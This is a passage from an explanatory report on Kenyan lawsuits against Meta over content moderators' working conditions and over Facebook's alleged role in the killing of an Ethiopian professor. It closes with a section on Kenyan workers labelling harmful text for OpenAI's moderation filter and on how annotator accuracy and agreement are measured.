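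Ongaya also had only untested written statements as evidence. To get temporary protection, the moderators had to show only that they had a good case on the face of it, and the judge was not supposed to conduct a mini-trial. Foxglove (2023) acknowledged at the time that the ruling could upend outsourced moderation only if the court confirmed it in the main case.

Ongaya nevertheless ordered the companies to keep the moderators employed until the case ended. During that time, they also had to extend contracts that were about to expire, provide proper psychiatric care and protect migrants from deportation. Meta could not use Majorel to replace the moderators unless they kept their jobs on terms at least as good. Ongaya also encouraged both sides to settle.

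### Failed mediation

Meta agreed to mediation in August 2023, and the two sides had 21 days. Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya, was due to lead it. The Associated Press reported in *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* that the talks had collapsed in October. Mercy Mutemi, the moderators' lawyer, told journalists that the companies had repeatedly asked for more time and then refused to accept responsibility. The mediation was confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check her account.

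The moderators then asked the court to find Meta in contempt, but the court refused in December 2023. The German broadcaster DW reported that the judge promised to give the case priority if the parties did not settle, so that the court could decide whether the moderators' accusations were true and what the companies owed them. Three years later, the court has still not decided.

### The Court of Appeal's two decisions

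On 20 September 2024 Meta won a partial victory in the Court of Appeal but lost *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), which dealt with jurisdiction in both cases. Meta's lawyer argued that the company had no physical or virtual presence in Kenya. She also said that a foreign company can dispute a court's power over it even if the court has given permission to serve it with court papers.

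Mutemi answered that Facebook had millions of users in Kenya, earned money from them and paid the country's digital service tax. She cited an Australian decision that the American company Valve carried on business in Australia because it had many online customers there and earned substantial revenue from them. The comparison only partly helps the moderators, because they were complaining about a job and Valve's customers about what it had sold them. Meta's involvement in the Nairobi office is more closely connected to the moderators' claims than its Kenyan users are.

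Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals. *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* (NTV Kenya) reports that the judges found the employment court had acted properly and within its powers when it stepped in to protect moderators who were about to lose their jobs. Both cases could then go to trial with Meta as a defendant.

Meta won a partial victory in *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), when the same court cancelled Ongaya's orders. The judges found that the orders were unfair to the companies and were in effect final, though made at a preliminary stage. Muthoni reports that the judges also objected to the orders having no expiry date. The moderators could still sue Meta, but the court no longer protected their jobs while their case was pending.

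NTV Kenya does not mention any decision by the appeal judges on who employed the moderators, so its report does not show whether they confirmed or rejected Ongaya's finding. The finding was provisional in any case, and the trial judge will have to consider the question again with full evidence.

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a Kenyan court hear the cases against Meta? | Yes, according to the Court of Appeal in 2024 |
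| Have the moderators served Meta abroad? | Yes, in both cases |
| Was Meta their employer? | Yes, according to an interim ruling in 2023, but a trial must decide |
| Did Meta or Sama violate their rights? | Undecided |
| Does either company owe them compensation? | Undecided |

### The cases in 2026

Nduma was due to give rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date. Capital News, in *Kenya* (2026), reported that the moderators were considering asking the chief justice to intervene. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which republished the story, described the postponement as a delay to the trial. This suggests the February rulings would not have been final judgments.

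In August another 30 former moderators were reported to be suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that a worker identified only as MAE accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not conform. The claim comes to 120 million shillings a person, more than twice the fixed damages each moderator seeks in *Arendse*.

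The dispute was still going on in November. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation for data workers and investigations into the companies. This suggests that no court had yet awarded compensation.

### How much the moderators want

News reports, including those from the Associated Press and DW (*Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators*, 2024), often say that the dismissed moderators want $1.6 billion. Nothias instead says the $1.6 billion is for a compensation fund that the claimants in the hate-speech case want Meta to create.

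The moderators' petition supports Nothias. According to Nduma's ruling, each moderator seeks 10 million shillings for unfair labour practices, 20 million for violations of constitutional rights and 20 million for damage to mental health. Those whom Majorel refused to hire seek another million. The claims therefore come to at most 51 million shillings each, or 9.4 billion for 185 people. At the exchange rate the Associated Press used for their salaries, the total is about $65 million.

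The petition also asks for higher pay, backdated to when each person started. Four years at the full 400,000 shillings a month that the moderators say they deserved would add about $25 million. For the total to reach $1.6 billion, each moderator's medical treatment would have to cost around $8 million, so the $1.6 billion figure almost certainly belongs to the other case.

### The American settlement

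In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a class action by American moderators who had repeatedly seen beheadings, child abuse and other disturbing material, the Associated Press reports. Facebook paid even though these moderators, like those in Kenya, had worked for outsourcing firms.

The settlement did not cover moderators in Kenya because a class action settlement pays only members of a class that the parties define and a court approves, and this class was limited to moderators who had worked in the United States. Moderators in Nairobi had no claim on the money, but they also gave up no rights. The settlement also gave them no precedent to rely on, because the parties settled without a court deciding whether Facebook was liable.

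The American case took about 20 months from filing to settlement, roughly as long as Motaung waited for permission to serve Meta. The American moderators could sue Facebook at home, without having to argue over whether the court had jurisdiction over it. That may not explain the difference, because Facebook may also have judged the American claims to be stronger or more expensive to fight. The moderators in Nairobi might have tried suing in California, but a judge there could have ruled that the case belonged in Kenya, where the office and most of the witnesses were.

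### Collecting the money abroad

If the moderators win, they can enforce the judgment against Sama in Kenya. They have asked the court to hold the companies jointly and severally liable, which would let them collect the full amount from whichever company could pay. If Meta refused to pay and had too little property in Kenya for the court to seize, the moderators would need help from courts in California or Ireland.

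The moderators could seek recognition of a Kenyan judgment in California under the state's Uniform Foreign-Country Money Judgments Recognition Act. The judgment would have to be for a sum of money and be final, conclusive and enforceable in Kenya. A Californian court would not retry the case, but Meta could object that the Kenyan court had lacked jurisdiction over it, that the company had not received proper notice, or that the proceedings had been unfair. Meta might also argue that part of the award was a penalty, which the law does not cover. Nor would the law cover an order to give people their jobs back or to set up a counselling service.

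Irish courts would apply stricter rules on jurisdiction unless a treaty provided otherwise. They generally recognise a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the country when the case began or submitted to its courts. In 2012 Ireland's Supreme Court declined to relax this rule for defendants that merely had a substantial connection with the country. Having Facebook users in Kenya would therefore not be enough. The moderators would probably have to show that Meta was present through the Nairobi office, and Meta would reply that the office was Sama's. In Motaung's case, Meta could also say that he had not yet served it properly when he filed the petition.

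Whether Sama was Meta's agent or only its supplier could therefore affect both who is found to have employed the moderators and whether they can collect any award. A detailed finding at trial, based on the outsourcing contract and cross-examined witnesses, would be much more useful in Dublin than Ongaya's provisional one.

Meta has protected its position by appearing in Motaung's case "under protest", meaning it took part to dispute jurisdiction. Defending itself fully at trial could weaken that protection, because a foreign court might decide that Meta had submitted to the Kenyan court's jurisdiction. If Meta stayed away, nobody would challenge the moderators' evidence against it. A settlement would avoid the choice between these risks, and Meta also has reasons to pay voluntarily, such as its reputation and its business in Kenya.

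### Jurisdiction or delay

Inside Kenya, the main barrier is now delay. Judges have refused every known request by Meta to be released from the two cases, even when they agreed with some of its reasons. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the High Court has also accepted jurisdiction in the hate-speech case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants sued. A Kenyan worker with a similar claim could reasonably expect to get Meta into court, though not quickly.

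Martha Dark, a director of Foxglove, accused Meta of using "legal tricks" to cause the delay. Meta's objections took up time, but some were sound. Gakeri agreed that Motaung should have asked for permission before serving Meta, and the Court of Appeal agreed that Ongaya had gone too far. Motaung's lawyers could have saved time by seeking permission at the start, as they did for the dismissed moderators.

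The dispute over jurisdiction also explains only about half of the wait. Motaung's case took 28 months to get from petition to the Court of Appeal's decision in September 2024. Another 26 months have passed, apparently without a trial. The court itself postponed the February 2026 rulings. Nduma had complained in 2023 that almost every other case before him began with a challenge to jurisdiction, which wasted time and added to the backlog. Some of the delay may therefore be due to an overloaded court, which would also slow a claim against a purely Kenyan employer.

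Delay is harder on the moderators than on Meta. Many came to Kenya on work permits that depended on their jobs, and those who leave the country will find it harder to give evidence. Motaung warned the Court of Appeal in 2023 that he could lose his witnesses. He had also asked the employment court to preserve evidence that Meta held, and a year later the court had not heard his request. The moderators cannot get the records from SRT without help from Meta or a court.

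## The Ethiopian case over hate speech on Facebook

Unlike the moderators in Nairobi, who sued over what their work had done to them, Abrham Meareg is suing over his father's killing, which he says their work failed to prevent. In October 2021, during Ethiopia's civil war, Facebook users accused his father of supporting the Tigrayan side and published his home address. A group of men shot his father dead on 3 November. Eight days later, Abrham says, Facebook told him that the posts had broken its rules.

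Abrham and two other petitioners took Meta to Kenya's High Court on 14 December 2022. One is Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who lives in Kenya. The other is the Katiba Institute, which describes itself in *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (2025) as a legal organisation that defends the Kenyan constitution. They want Meta to stop violent posts from spreading, to employ enough moderators who know the languages and cultures involved, and to set up the $1.6 billion fund for victims, according to Nothias. No court has yet decided whether Meta did anything wrong.

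### The posts about Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare Abrha was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University. The first post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting Ethiopia's government. Goldberg (2026), in *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’*, reports that users also published his department and address, and that a second post the next day encouraged readers to "drink his blood". Other users rushed to deny the accusations. According to Gathimba, some commenters complained that the posts would only warn the professor, and they told people to act quickly.

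Abrham told Goldberg that he reported the posts through Facebook's online tool as soon as he learned of them and kept reporting them, but that Facebook ignored him. About three weeks after the first post, masked men on motorbikes followed his father home from the university and shot him outside the house. *What could Meta’s US settlement mean around the world* (الكرمي, 2026), a reposted Guardian article, dates the killing to October, but Gathimba's more detailed account dates it to 3 November.

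Facebook's late reply is the strongest evidence about moderation in the case. If Abrham's account of the reply is right, Facebook agreed that the posts broke its rules, so the two sides need not argue over whether the posts were merely harsh political speech. But the reply does not explain the delay. A moderator might have read the posts in October and left them up, or the reports might have waited in a queue until November.

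It is harder to prove that removing the posts would have saved Meareg's life. Abrham says that the killers quoted what they had seen on Facebook to justify themselves. If witnesses confirm this, it would link the posts to the murder. Meta could argue that people in Bahir Dar could have found a well-known professor without Facebook, or that the killers had seen the posts before any moderator could reasonably have acted. The second argument is weaker the longer the posts stayed up.

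Tekle survived, but says he can't safely return to Ethiopia. Facebook users falsely called him an agent of the Tigrayan party, and he received death threats after writing a report on violence by all sides in the war. He was living in Kenya at the time, so his claim has a connection to the country that Abrham's lacks.

### Ranking, staffing and wrong decisions

The petitioners blame Meta's software as well as its moderators. They say Facebook's ranking system, which chooses the posts each user sees, favours posts that provoke a reaction, and that people learn to write more of them as a result. "The darker the content, the higher the likelihood it will be prioritized," they wrote, as quoted in Mwananchi's *Blow to Meta as court allows petition by Ethiopians to proceed*.

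There is some evidence that Meta knew of this problem. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents, told the US Senate in October 2021 that Facebook's ranking was "literally fanning ethnic violence". Gathimba reports that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals could lower its measure of user interaction. This evidence concerns Facebook's general practice. To show that the software promoted the posts about Meareg, the petitioners would need Meta's records of who saw them and why.

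Moderators have little control over ranking. They can remove a post, but the ranking software may have shown it to thousands of people before a moderator opens it.

The petitioners also say Meta had too few moderators for Ethiopia. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which supports Abrham, told Goldberg there were about 25 at the time of the killing, and that they covered three of the country's 86 languages. Meta has said it employs staff with local knowledge and is improving its ability to catch harmful posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. Both accounts could be true, because Meta did not limit its statement to human reviewers or say when it began to cover each language.

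At the pace Sama's moderators described, 50 seconds a post for eight hours, 25 people could review at most 14,400 posts a day, or an average of about 10,300 if each had two days off a week. Whether that was enough depends on how many Ethiopian posts were flagged by users and software, and how many of those were urgent. Meta also says that fewer than 10% of Ethiopians use Facebook, but in a country of about 120 million people that could still mean several hundred thousand users for each moderator.

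One of the organisations supporting the petition told Kenya's High Court that the Nairobi centre moderated posts in Amharic and had failed to remove the posts about Meareg that Abrham reported. Sama employed Amharic speakers, so a complete lack of them probably does not explain the failure, but there may have been too few.

Abrham also blames the moderators, telling the court that the violations against his family resulted from a decision in Nairobi not to take the posts down. That would be a clear failure of human oversight. But no public evidence so far shows that a moderator opened the posts before the killing, and Meta's software handles some reports by itself.

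Meta also runs a "trusted partner" programme, through which local organisations alert it to dangerous posts. According to Gathimba, Ethiopian partners said that Meta was complacent about their reports, and one recalled Facebook staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". If that is accurate, Facebook's own staff were reluctant to remove such posts, and a better outsourcing firm would not have solved the problem.

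| Alleged failure | Who had control | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| The software spread the posts | Meta | How many people saw the posts, and why the software chose them |
| There were too few suitable moderators | Meta, which bought the work, and Sama, which recruited | Staffing and waiting times for Amharic |
| A moderator wrongly left the posts up | The moderator, working under Meta's rules and a time target | Decisions and timings in SRT, Meta's review program |

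Meta probably holds most of these records. They would also help to divide responsibility between Meta and Sama, which the petitioners did not sue.

### How often moderators are wrong

There appears to be no published error rate for Amharic moderation during the war. An overall rate could also mislead, because moderators can err either by removing a harmless post or by leaving up a dangerous one. If 500 of 10,000 flagged posts were real threats, a moderator who approved all 10,000 would be right 95% of the time but miss every threat.

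Sama's audit scores do not solve this problem, because they did not distinguish missed threats from threats filed under the wrong rule, and they could not include posts that no moderator saw.

A moderator who follows a rule correctly can still make a bad decision if the rule is wrong. The Legal Journal on Technology's *TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), addressed to the body that Meta funds to review its decisions, criticises Meta's treatment of the Kikuyu word "tugeges". Meta defined the word as "retarded Kikuyu" and treated it as a slur, while Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission sees it more as a political term for people who follow a leader blindly. This is one commenter's account of a disputed word, but it shows how local knowledge can be wasted, because a Kikuyu-speaking moderator in Nairobi who knew the political meaning would still have to apply Meta's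 definition.

The consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) reviewed Meta's content moderation for the company in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022). BSR examined company information, consulted Meta staff and outside groups, and concluded that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had also sent some Palestinian posts to Arabic reviewers who did not know the dialect.

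BSR had better access to Meta than most researchers get, although Meta paid for the work. Its conclusions cover a few weeks of one conflict and compare two languages, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for Ethiopia. They show that "Arabic" is too broad a category for assigning posts to reviewers, because Arabic speakers from Casablanca and Gaza may misread each other's insults.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found a similar problem when it studied the moderation of Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in north-west Africa. Moderators said they had to judge posts in Arabic dialects they did not understand. The centre also studied Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The research relied on surveys and interviews, which can help explain how mistakes happen but can't show how common they are. Users usually can't tell whether a person or a classifier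 removed their post, and interviewees can't report threats they never saw.

In its newest measurement, Meta claims that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people. This is a relative figure, so if people make 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the software would make 87, and if people make 300, it would make 261.

None of this research compares offshore reviewers with domestic ones, and no published study seems to. To make that comparison, researchers would need to give both groups the same posts, rules and time limits, and have people who know the language and context agree on the right answers. They would also have to match the groups for experience and language. Otherwise they might find that Amharic speakers in Nairobi outperform English speakers in Texas on Amharic posts, which would not show the effect of moving work abroad.

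The available evidence suggests that the dialect a reviewer speaks, the rules they follow and the time they have matter more than the country they work in. The petitioners want more moderators with the right knowledge, and do not object to moderation in Kenya.

### Why the High Court accepted the case

In September 2023, Meta asked the High Court to strike out the petition. Emma Pagan, a senior Meta lawyer, argued that Kenya's constitution could not apply to an American company over events in Ethiopia. Abrham and Tekle were both Ethiopians who had opened their Facebook accounts in Ethiopia. Pagan said that Meta had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya and that its contractor had stopped moderating in March 2023. She added that no one in Kenya could carry out an order to change Facebook's algorithm.

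The petitioners answered that the decisions they complained about had been made in Nairobi. They also cited the harmful posts Facebook showed to users in Kenya, the advertising it sold there, the tax it paid on that business, and Tekle's residence in the country.

Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's request on 3 April 2025. He held that the court could consider what moderators based in Kenya did or failed to do, even if it affected people in other countries. Gathimba describes the Nairobi centre, which was operating when the petitioners sued, as the basis for the court's jurisdiction. An outsourcing firm ran the centre, and Meta had argued that the firm's staff were not its own.

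Mugambi decided only that the petition deserved a hearing, which was a narrower victory than some of the celebrations suggested. Kenyan judges strike out a case only if it is hopeless, and Mugambi noted that the two sides disagreed about the facts. He did not find that moderators in Nairobi had handled the posts about Meareg, or that Kenya's constitution protected a man killed in Ethiopia.

Mugambi also asked the chief justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges, which Kenyan law requires for constitutional cases that raise substantial new questions. He listed three questions for the bench: what responsibility platforms have for harm involving AI, whether Meta's algorithms deliberately treat some regions worse than others, and how far the court's jurisdiction extends when a digital decision made in Kenya affects rights elsewhere. Because of the third question, the bench will have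 to return to jurisdiction, the issue on which Meta had just lost.

Meta at first supported sending the case to a larger bench but withdrew its support in November 2023. The company had called the petitioners' legal theory unprecedented, which made it difficult to argue that the case raised nothing new.

### If Meta closes a review centre

If a Nairobi review centre gives Kenyan courts jurisdiction, Meta might be able to prevent future lawsuits there by moving its moderators to another country. That would depend on which date the courts use to decide whether they have jurisdiction.

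The centre was open in October 2021, when users posted about Meareg, and in December 2022, when the petitioners sued, so Mugambi did not need to decide whether it had to be open at the time of the harm or at the time of the lawsuit. It had closed by the time he ruled. His reasoning concerns what moderators in Kenya did or failed to do, which points towards the time of the harm. On that reading, someone could still sue today over a decision made in Nairobi in 2021, subject to any time limit. If the centre had to be open on the day of filing, as Gathimba's summary could suggest, the same person would be too late.

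The date of the harm is the better test for jurisdiction, because a company should not be able to escape responsibility for a decision by closing the office where someone made it. Courts do not normally lose jurisdiction over a road accident because the driver has since moved away. The counterargument is that Meta did not choose to make Kenya responsible for the whole region's disputes, and that the court has little practical control over how Facebook works now that the centre has closed.

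The petitioners' best argument would not apply to harm that happens after a closure. If moderators in Ghana misjudged a post about someone in Ethiopia who was then killed, both the decision and the death would have happened outside Kenya. A claimant might sue in Ghana instead, but would have to persuade a court there to accept similar reasoning. If software in the United States made the decision, there might be no African review centre on which to base a claim. Meta's plan to replace outside reviewers with AI could therefore make this route to court less useful, whatever its reasons for the change.

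Without a local review centre, Kenyan users could still argue that Facebook recommends posts to them and sells advertising in their country, and that a person threatened in Nairobi suffers the harm there. Mugambi recorded these arguments but did not rely on them. A later case without such a centre would test whether they are enough by themselves.

It is also unclear how completely Meta left Nairobi. Pagan's statement covered only Sama, and Majorel was training new moderators in Kenya that year. A future claimant would want to know who reviewed the relevant post and in which office before accepting that the post had no connection with Kenya.

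Davis Malombe, who heads one of the organisations supporting the petitioners, told the court that closing the centre could also make hateful posts more common, though he gave no measurements. If Meta closed centres to avoid lawsuits without replacing the moderators' knowledge of local languages, people in the region would lose some protection against such posts and a way to complain about that loss.

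### The clause that sends disputes to California

Meta also argued that Abrham had agreed to sue elsewhere. Facebook's terms of service contain a forum clause, which specifies where disputes will be heard. The version Meta cited names the federal court for the Northern District of California and the state courts in San Mateo County, where Meta has its headquarters.

Companies use these clauses for a legitimate reason. Without one, a service with billions of users might have to defend similar claims in almost every country, under different procedures. But under such a clause, someone in Bahir Dar would have to find an American lawyer and pursue a case from Ethiopia.

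The petitioners replied that they were suing Meta for violating constitutional rights, not for breaking a contract, and that a contract claim could not give them the remedies they want. They also argued that the clause covered a person's own use of Facebook, while Abrham was complaining about other people's posts. That distinction is sensible but does not fully hold, because Abrham also complains that nobody answered when he reported the posts with Facebook's own tool.

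The argument for applying a forum clause is even weaker for people who never accepted it, and anyone can be the subject of a Facebook post without having an account. Meta seems to have recognised that the clause did not cover everyone in the case. As a fallback, it asked the court to remove Abrham and the Katiba Institute, which would have left Tekle.

Meta had used the clause to support a broader argument that courts should not decide a constitutional question if ordinary law can settle the dispute. Mugambi held that this principle did not take away the court's jurisdiction, but he did not analyse the wording of the clause. Meta may therefore still be able to argue on appeal that he should have dealt with the clause separately.

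### How Abrham's claim would fare in the United States

A case in California would probably be much harder to win. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person wrote, and strangers wrote the posts about Meareg.

The section would be a strong defence against a claim that a moderator wrongly left the posts up, because deciding whether to remove something is what publishers do. Accusing Meta of hiring too few moderators might not avoid this defence, because the harm would still come from Facebook's failure to remove other people's posts.

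Claimants have a better argument about ranking, because they can say that Meta's software promoted a post and that the promotion was Meta's own conduct. American courts have disagreed about this argument. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted a version of it in *Anderson v. TikTok* in 2024, after a child died attempting a challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has generally protected recommendation systems that treat harmful posts like any others. The Supreme Court left the question open in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023.

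The closest American parallel is a lawsuit by two Rohingya women from Myanmar, who say Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages during the genocide there. In 2026 they asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider their case, and Meta replied that the court's interpretation of Section 230 did not need revisiting, as reported in Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. A federal judge in California would have to follow that interpretation in a case brought by Abrham. A state judge in San Mateo would not, but Section 230 itself would still apply.

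Other American claims against Meta have gone better. الكرمي reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by 29 states, which accused it of designing products that addicted young people. Claims about product design can therefore be expensive for Meta. But the states were protecting their own residents, and a settlement does not bind a judge in a case about a killing in Ethiopia.

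The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over some serious violations of international law, but the Supreme Court has limited it mostly to claims about conduct in the United States. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), which concerned child slavery on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast, the Court held that general business decisions made at an American headquarters were not enough. Abrham could reply that Meta's engineers built the ranking system in California, which is a closer link than supervising a foreign supplier. He would still have to show that Meta's conduct violated international law, and carelessness would probably not be enough.

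He could instead bring an ordinary claim for wrongful death. Meta might argue that Ethiopian law applied, or that Section 230 blocked the claim anyway. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York applied Section 230 to a lawsuit over Hamas attacks in Israel, so violence abroad does not remove the protection. Meta would have more difficulty arguing that a Californian court was too far from the evidence, because it had insisted that Abrham sue there.

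The filing deadline is another obstacle. California normally allows two years to sue for wrongful death, and Meareg died more than five years ago. Abrham could ask a judge not to count the time he has spent suing in Kenya, because he began that case within 14 months of the killing, but the judge might refuse.

The forum clause could therefore affect whether Abrham's case is heard, as well as travel and legal fees. A judge in Kenya has agreed that the case deserves a hearing, but a judge in California might dismiss it before Meta had to hand over any records about the posts.

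Section 230 does not bind Kenyan courts, but it could still matter if the petitioners won money in Kenya and tried to collect it in California. Meta might then argue that enforcing the judgment would conflict with American public policy. California's law on foreign judgments would not help the petitioners enforce an order to change how Facebook ranks posts.

### The hearing of 12 November 2026

The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. The petitioners had applied to add new evidence, and the judges were to hear Meta's objections, according to Gathimba. The outcome does not appear to be public, so it is not clear whether the petitioners can use the evidence.

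Meta has also appealed against Mugambi's ruling. Dark told Goldberg in October that she expected the Court of Appeal's decision "any day now". If Meta wins, the High Court may never consider the new evidence. If it loses, the case can move towards a hearing on the posts, where the petitioners could press Meta to explain what happened to Abrham's reports in the weeks before his father's death.

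## Labelling text for OpenAI, and how accurate annotators are

While Sama's moderators in Nairobi were judging Facebook posts, about three dozen other Sama employees in Kenya were labelling passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter that detects such text, and later built it into its chatbot, ChatGPT. The filter learned from their labels what to block, but the workers made no decisions about live conversations.

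### The contracts with Sama

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, according to *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023). They got a basic salary of $170 a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. Quality analysts, who checked the others' labels, could take home up to $2 an hour.

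Sama told Perrigo that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits and supervisors. The gap between the price and the wage was therefore not all profit, but even at the highest wage Sama gave, a worker took home about 30% of what OpenAI paid. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets.

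Three workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70. Passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000, and an ordinary reader needs around four minutes to read 1,000 words. At 250 passages a shift, workers could not have read many of the long ones in full.

| Passages per nine-hour shift | Average time per passage | Labels OpenAI would get for $150,000 |
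|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama's figure) | 7.7 minutes | about 93,000 |
| 150 (workers' lower figure) | 3.6 minutes | about 200,000 |
| 250 (workers' higher figure) | 2.2 minutes | about 333,000 |

The last column uses OpenAI's statement that the contracts were worth about $150,000 in the end, which would pay for 12,000 hours. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. That number fits Sama's figure better, but the dispute remains open because several workers may have labelled each passage, which is a common way to check labels.

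Some passages were hard to label however much time a worker had. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence, because it began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. The document Perrigo read contains no answer.

By then Sama had cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama says it cancelled because of a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images, for which OpenAI sent extra instructions that mentioned illegal categories. A billing document shows that Sama delivered 1,400 images, some labelled with OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse, and that OpenAI paid $787.50. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication, and that it had not opened the files.

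Four workers said managers gave them a different explanation, that Sama was ending the work because of Perrigo's article about the Facebook centre, which TIME had published on 14 February. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing supports the workers' version but does not rule out Sama's, because the image pilot took place in the same month. All four said the job had scarred them mentally, but its end also cost them money. Most of the team moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs.

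### How a wrong label becomes a wrong decision

OpenAI's researchers explained how they built a moderation filter in a paper by Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They mention only "data vendors", so this is probably, but not certainly, the filter that Sama's workers helped to train. A label affects the filter's decisions in four steps:

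1. OpenAI selects text for labelling. It takes some at random, and some because an earlier version of the filter rated it as probably harmful or was unsure about it.
2. An annotator reads the text and assigns it to a category, such as hate or violence, or marks it as safe.
3. Training software adjusts the filter's internal numbers, called weights, until the filter's scores come close to the annotators' labels.
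4. The filter scores new text from users. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the product can block the text.

If a hurried annotator marks a harmless sentence as hateful, the filter may give higher hate scores to other sentences that use the same words. Markov and colleagues noticed that their filter could treat the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful. They suspected this was because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful and four were safe. One safe example warned that people who threaten to kill immigrants go to jail. If an annotator had mislabelled it as hateful, the split would have been 18 to three, and the training data would have linked the phrase even more strongly with hate.

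In this case, the researchers blamed the mix of examples rather than the labels. A filter can therefore make mistakes even when every annotator has done good work, so a company can't fairly blame annotators for every mistake.

Meta's software can record which Facebook moderator removed a post, but nobody can look up whose labels led to a filter's decision. Each of the filter's weights reflects the combined effect of many thousands of examples, and contains no record of which examples changed it or who labelled them. OpenAI also combined its annotators' labels with public datasets and with text that its own models had written. If a company keeps only the majority vote on an item, it loses the individual labels as well. Researchers can estimate which training examples most influenced a decision, but such an estimate would be weak evidence against a particular worker.

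OpenAI could still look for mistakes in bulk. It split the training data in two, trained a separate filter on each half, and used each filter to score the other half. If a filter's score conflicted with a label, the software flagged that label. Auditors checked some of the flagged labels, and if more than 30% of those were wrong, annotators labelled the whole flagged batch again. This method should find one person's slips, but it would tend to miss a mistake that most annotators made, because both filters would have learned it.

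Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and OpenAI had not rigorously tested the filter on them. The Facebook centre hired people in Kenya for the languages they spoke, but Swahili or Amharic would have been of little use for this job.

### Test items, votes and kappa

Clients often check annotators by mixing in test items whose answers they already know. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), a study of app reviews and other user feedback, used this method on the crowdwork platform Figure Eight. Workers first had to pass ten test items, and after that one item in every ten was a test. Of the 711 people who started, 555 passed the checks and contributed labels, a third of them from Venezuela. About a third of all answers were to test items, which adds considerably to the cost.

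Test items have to be clear so that the client can be sure of the answers. They catch people who do not read or understand the task, but they are a poor measure of how someone handles difficult items. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, researchers required applicants to get at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right. They chose 16 of 50 people, all native English speakers with degrees from the United States, Britain or Canada, and paid them $16 an hour. On the real comparisons, the annotators agreed only 67% of the time.

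Another method is to have several people label each item and take the most common answer. OpenAI researchers tried this with comparisons of summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three agreed 77% of the time. If the annotators had made their mistakes independently, the majority should have reached about 81%. The smaller gain suggests that they often made the same mistakes, though the researchers' own judgements may also have been inconsistent.

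Clients can also measure annotator agreement, which is how often independent annotators give the same item the same label. A simple percentage is misleading when most items are harmless. Suppose two annotators each flag 100 of 1,000 posts and agree on 900:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First annotator passes | 50 | 850 | 900 |
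| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If both had flagged 10% of posts at random, they would both have flagged 1% (0.1 × 0.1) and both have passed 81% (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got from chance towards perfect agreement:

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators in this example agreed on only 50 of the 150 posts that at least one of them flagged, even though their overall agreement was 90%.

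Real results for hate speech are similar. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 across languages.

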